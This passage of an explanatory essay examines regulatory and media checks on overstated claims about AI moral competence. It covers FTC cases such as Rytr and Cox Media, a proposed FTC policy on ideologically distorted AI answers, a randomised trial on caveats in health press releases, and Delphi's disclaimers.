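Consumer law seldom reaches researchers, who made most of the claims about moral machines. The FTC regulates trade, and a paper that reports an experiment isn't normally an offer to sell anything. The FTC also has little authority over universities and non-profit institutes, and the institute that built Delphi let people use it for free. Researchers are also less exposed when they make forecasts. Fleischaker advises companies that statements about future plans may carry a different risk from claims about what a product does now, and Arkin's boldest statements were about the future.

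A company that sold moral advice would be much more exposed. The FTC doesn't always need to prove a claim false. DLA Piper notes that in several recent cases the agency alleged only that a company lacked enough evidence for what it said, and evidence of moral competence would be hard to produce because nobody has an agreed test for it. User ratings might not be enough. Fleischaker reports that the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews American advertisements, has criticised AI companies for supporting productivity claims with users' impressions instead of measurements. An advertisement for a chatbot with "expert moral judgement", based on how much people liked its answers, would have the same weakness. The division's decisions don't have the force of law, but regulators and lawyers cite them.

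The FTC has since withdrawn one of its original cases. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews, and a 2024 order banned it from offering any AI service that generates reviews. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025 because it concluded that the complaint did not meet the law's requirements and that the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that this was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review all its final orders.

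This reversal has limited relevance to overclaims, because the FTC had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive others, not of exaggerating what its software could do. When it dropped the case, the FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities. Five months later, in the Cox Media case, it again accused firms of supplying the means to deceive, but this time because they had written misleading sales material.

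A newer proposal could affect moral claims. FTC (2026) asked for comments by 31 July on a policy under which companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier initiatives dealt mostly with claims about what AI can do. Under the proposal, a developer might have to worry about how it trained a model as well as how it advertised it. Training a model to give acceptable moral answers means choosing some values over others, and officials may disagree about whether that choice is ideological.

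### Caveats in the news

The public mostly hears about research through the news, and reporters often start from a press release. Most of the evidence on whether careful press releases produce careful news comes from health research. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) recounts earlier findings that many exaggerations in health news were already in the university's press release, which scientists approve, and that exaggeration was not associated with more coverage.

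*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent the researchers 312 press releases just before issuing them. For some releases, the researchers suggested matching the main claim to the evidence, so that "drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" if the scientists had only observed a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the research could establish a cause. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices were free to refuse, and turned down about 40% of the suggestions. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

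| Share of news with | Assigned to the change | Not assigned | Press release had the feature | Press release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | 0% |

The first two columns of figures preserve the random assignment, so they are the fairer test. They show a small improvement in headlines, but the difference for statements about cause could be chance. The other two columns compare press releases by their final wording. Those differences are much larger, but this may be partly because more careful press offices also deal with more careful reporters. The random comparison was weak partly because many press releases in the control group were already cautious.

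Adams and colleagues found no sign that matching a press release's claims to the evidence reduced its news coverage. Overall, 55% of press releases made the news, whether or not the researchers had assigned them to that change. A university that exaggerates to get attention may therefore gain nothing. Even when a press release included a caveat, four out of five news stories left it out, so a researcher who wants a qualification to survive should put it in the headline claim.

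Press officers may also have changed their practice without a trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a fall in exaggerated causal claims after researchers published their findings and discussed them with press officers. The timing alone doesn't prove that the discussions caused the fall, but the researchers believed that most exaggeration was unintentional, which would make it easier to correct.

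Nobody seems to have run such a trial on AI news, and the rule would need adapting. Health researchers can sort most studies into experiments and correlations. For moral AI, the equivalent might be to keep the word "rated" whenever the evidence is people's ratings. "People rate AI's moral explanations above students'" is accurate and nearly as short as "AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments".

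### Overcorrection and ignored disclaimers

Corrections can introduce errors of their own, including underclaiming. Human Rights Watch criticised Arkin's optimism but overstated its own forecast, and Sharkey got a detail of the governor's software wrong. Errors like these give the original researchers something easy to rebut, and they can then ignore the better objections. The press-release trial suggests a useful safeguard, which is to match the wording to the evidence, since adding "may" to every claim hides how good the evidence is. Adams and colleagues asked for "may" when the evidence was a correlation, but left "increases" in place when there had been an experiment.

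Delphi's disclaimers went up within days, far sooner than any critique, and every visitor soon had to accept them. But it is doubtful that they changed how people took the verdicts, since in some of the later chatbot experiments, naming ChatGPT as the source barely reduced the influence of its advice.

A disclaimer can also make it easier to leave the claim uncorrected. The institute kept announcing Delphi as a step toward machine morality after the warnings were up. A qualification in every verdict would have been much harder to ignore.
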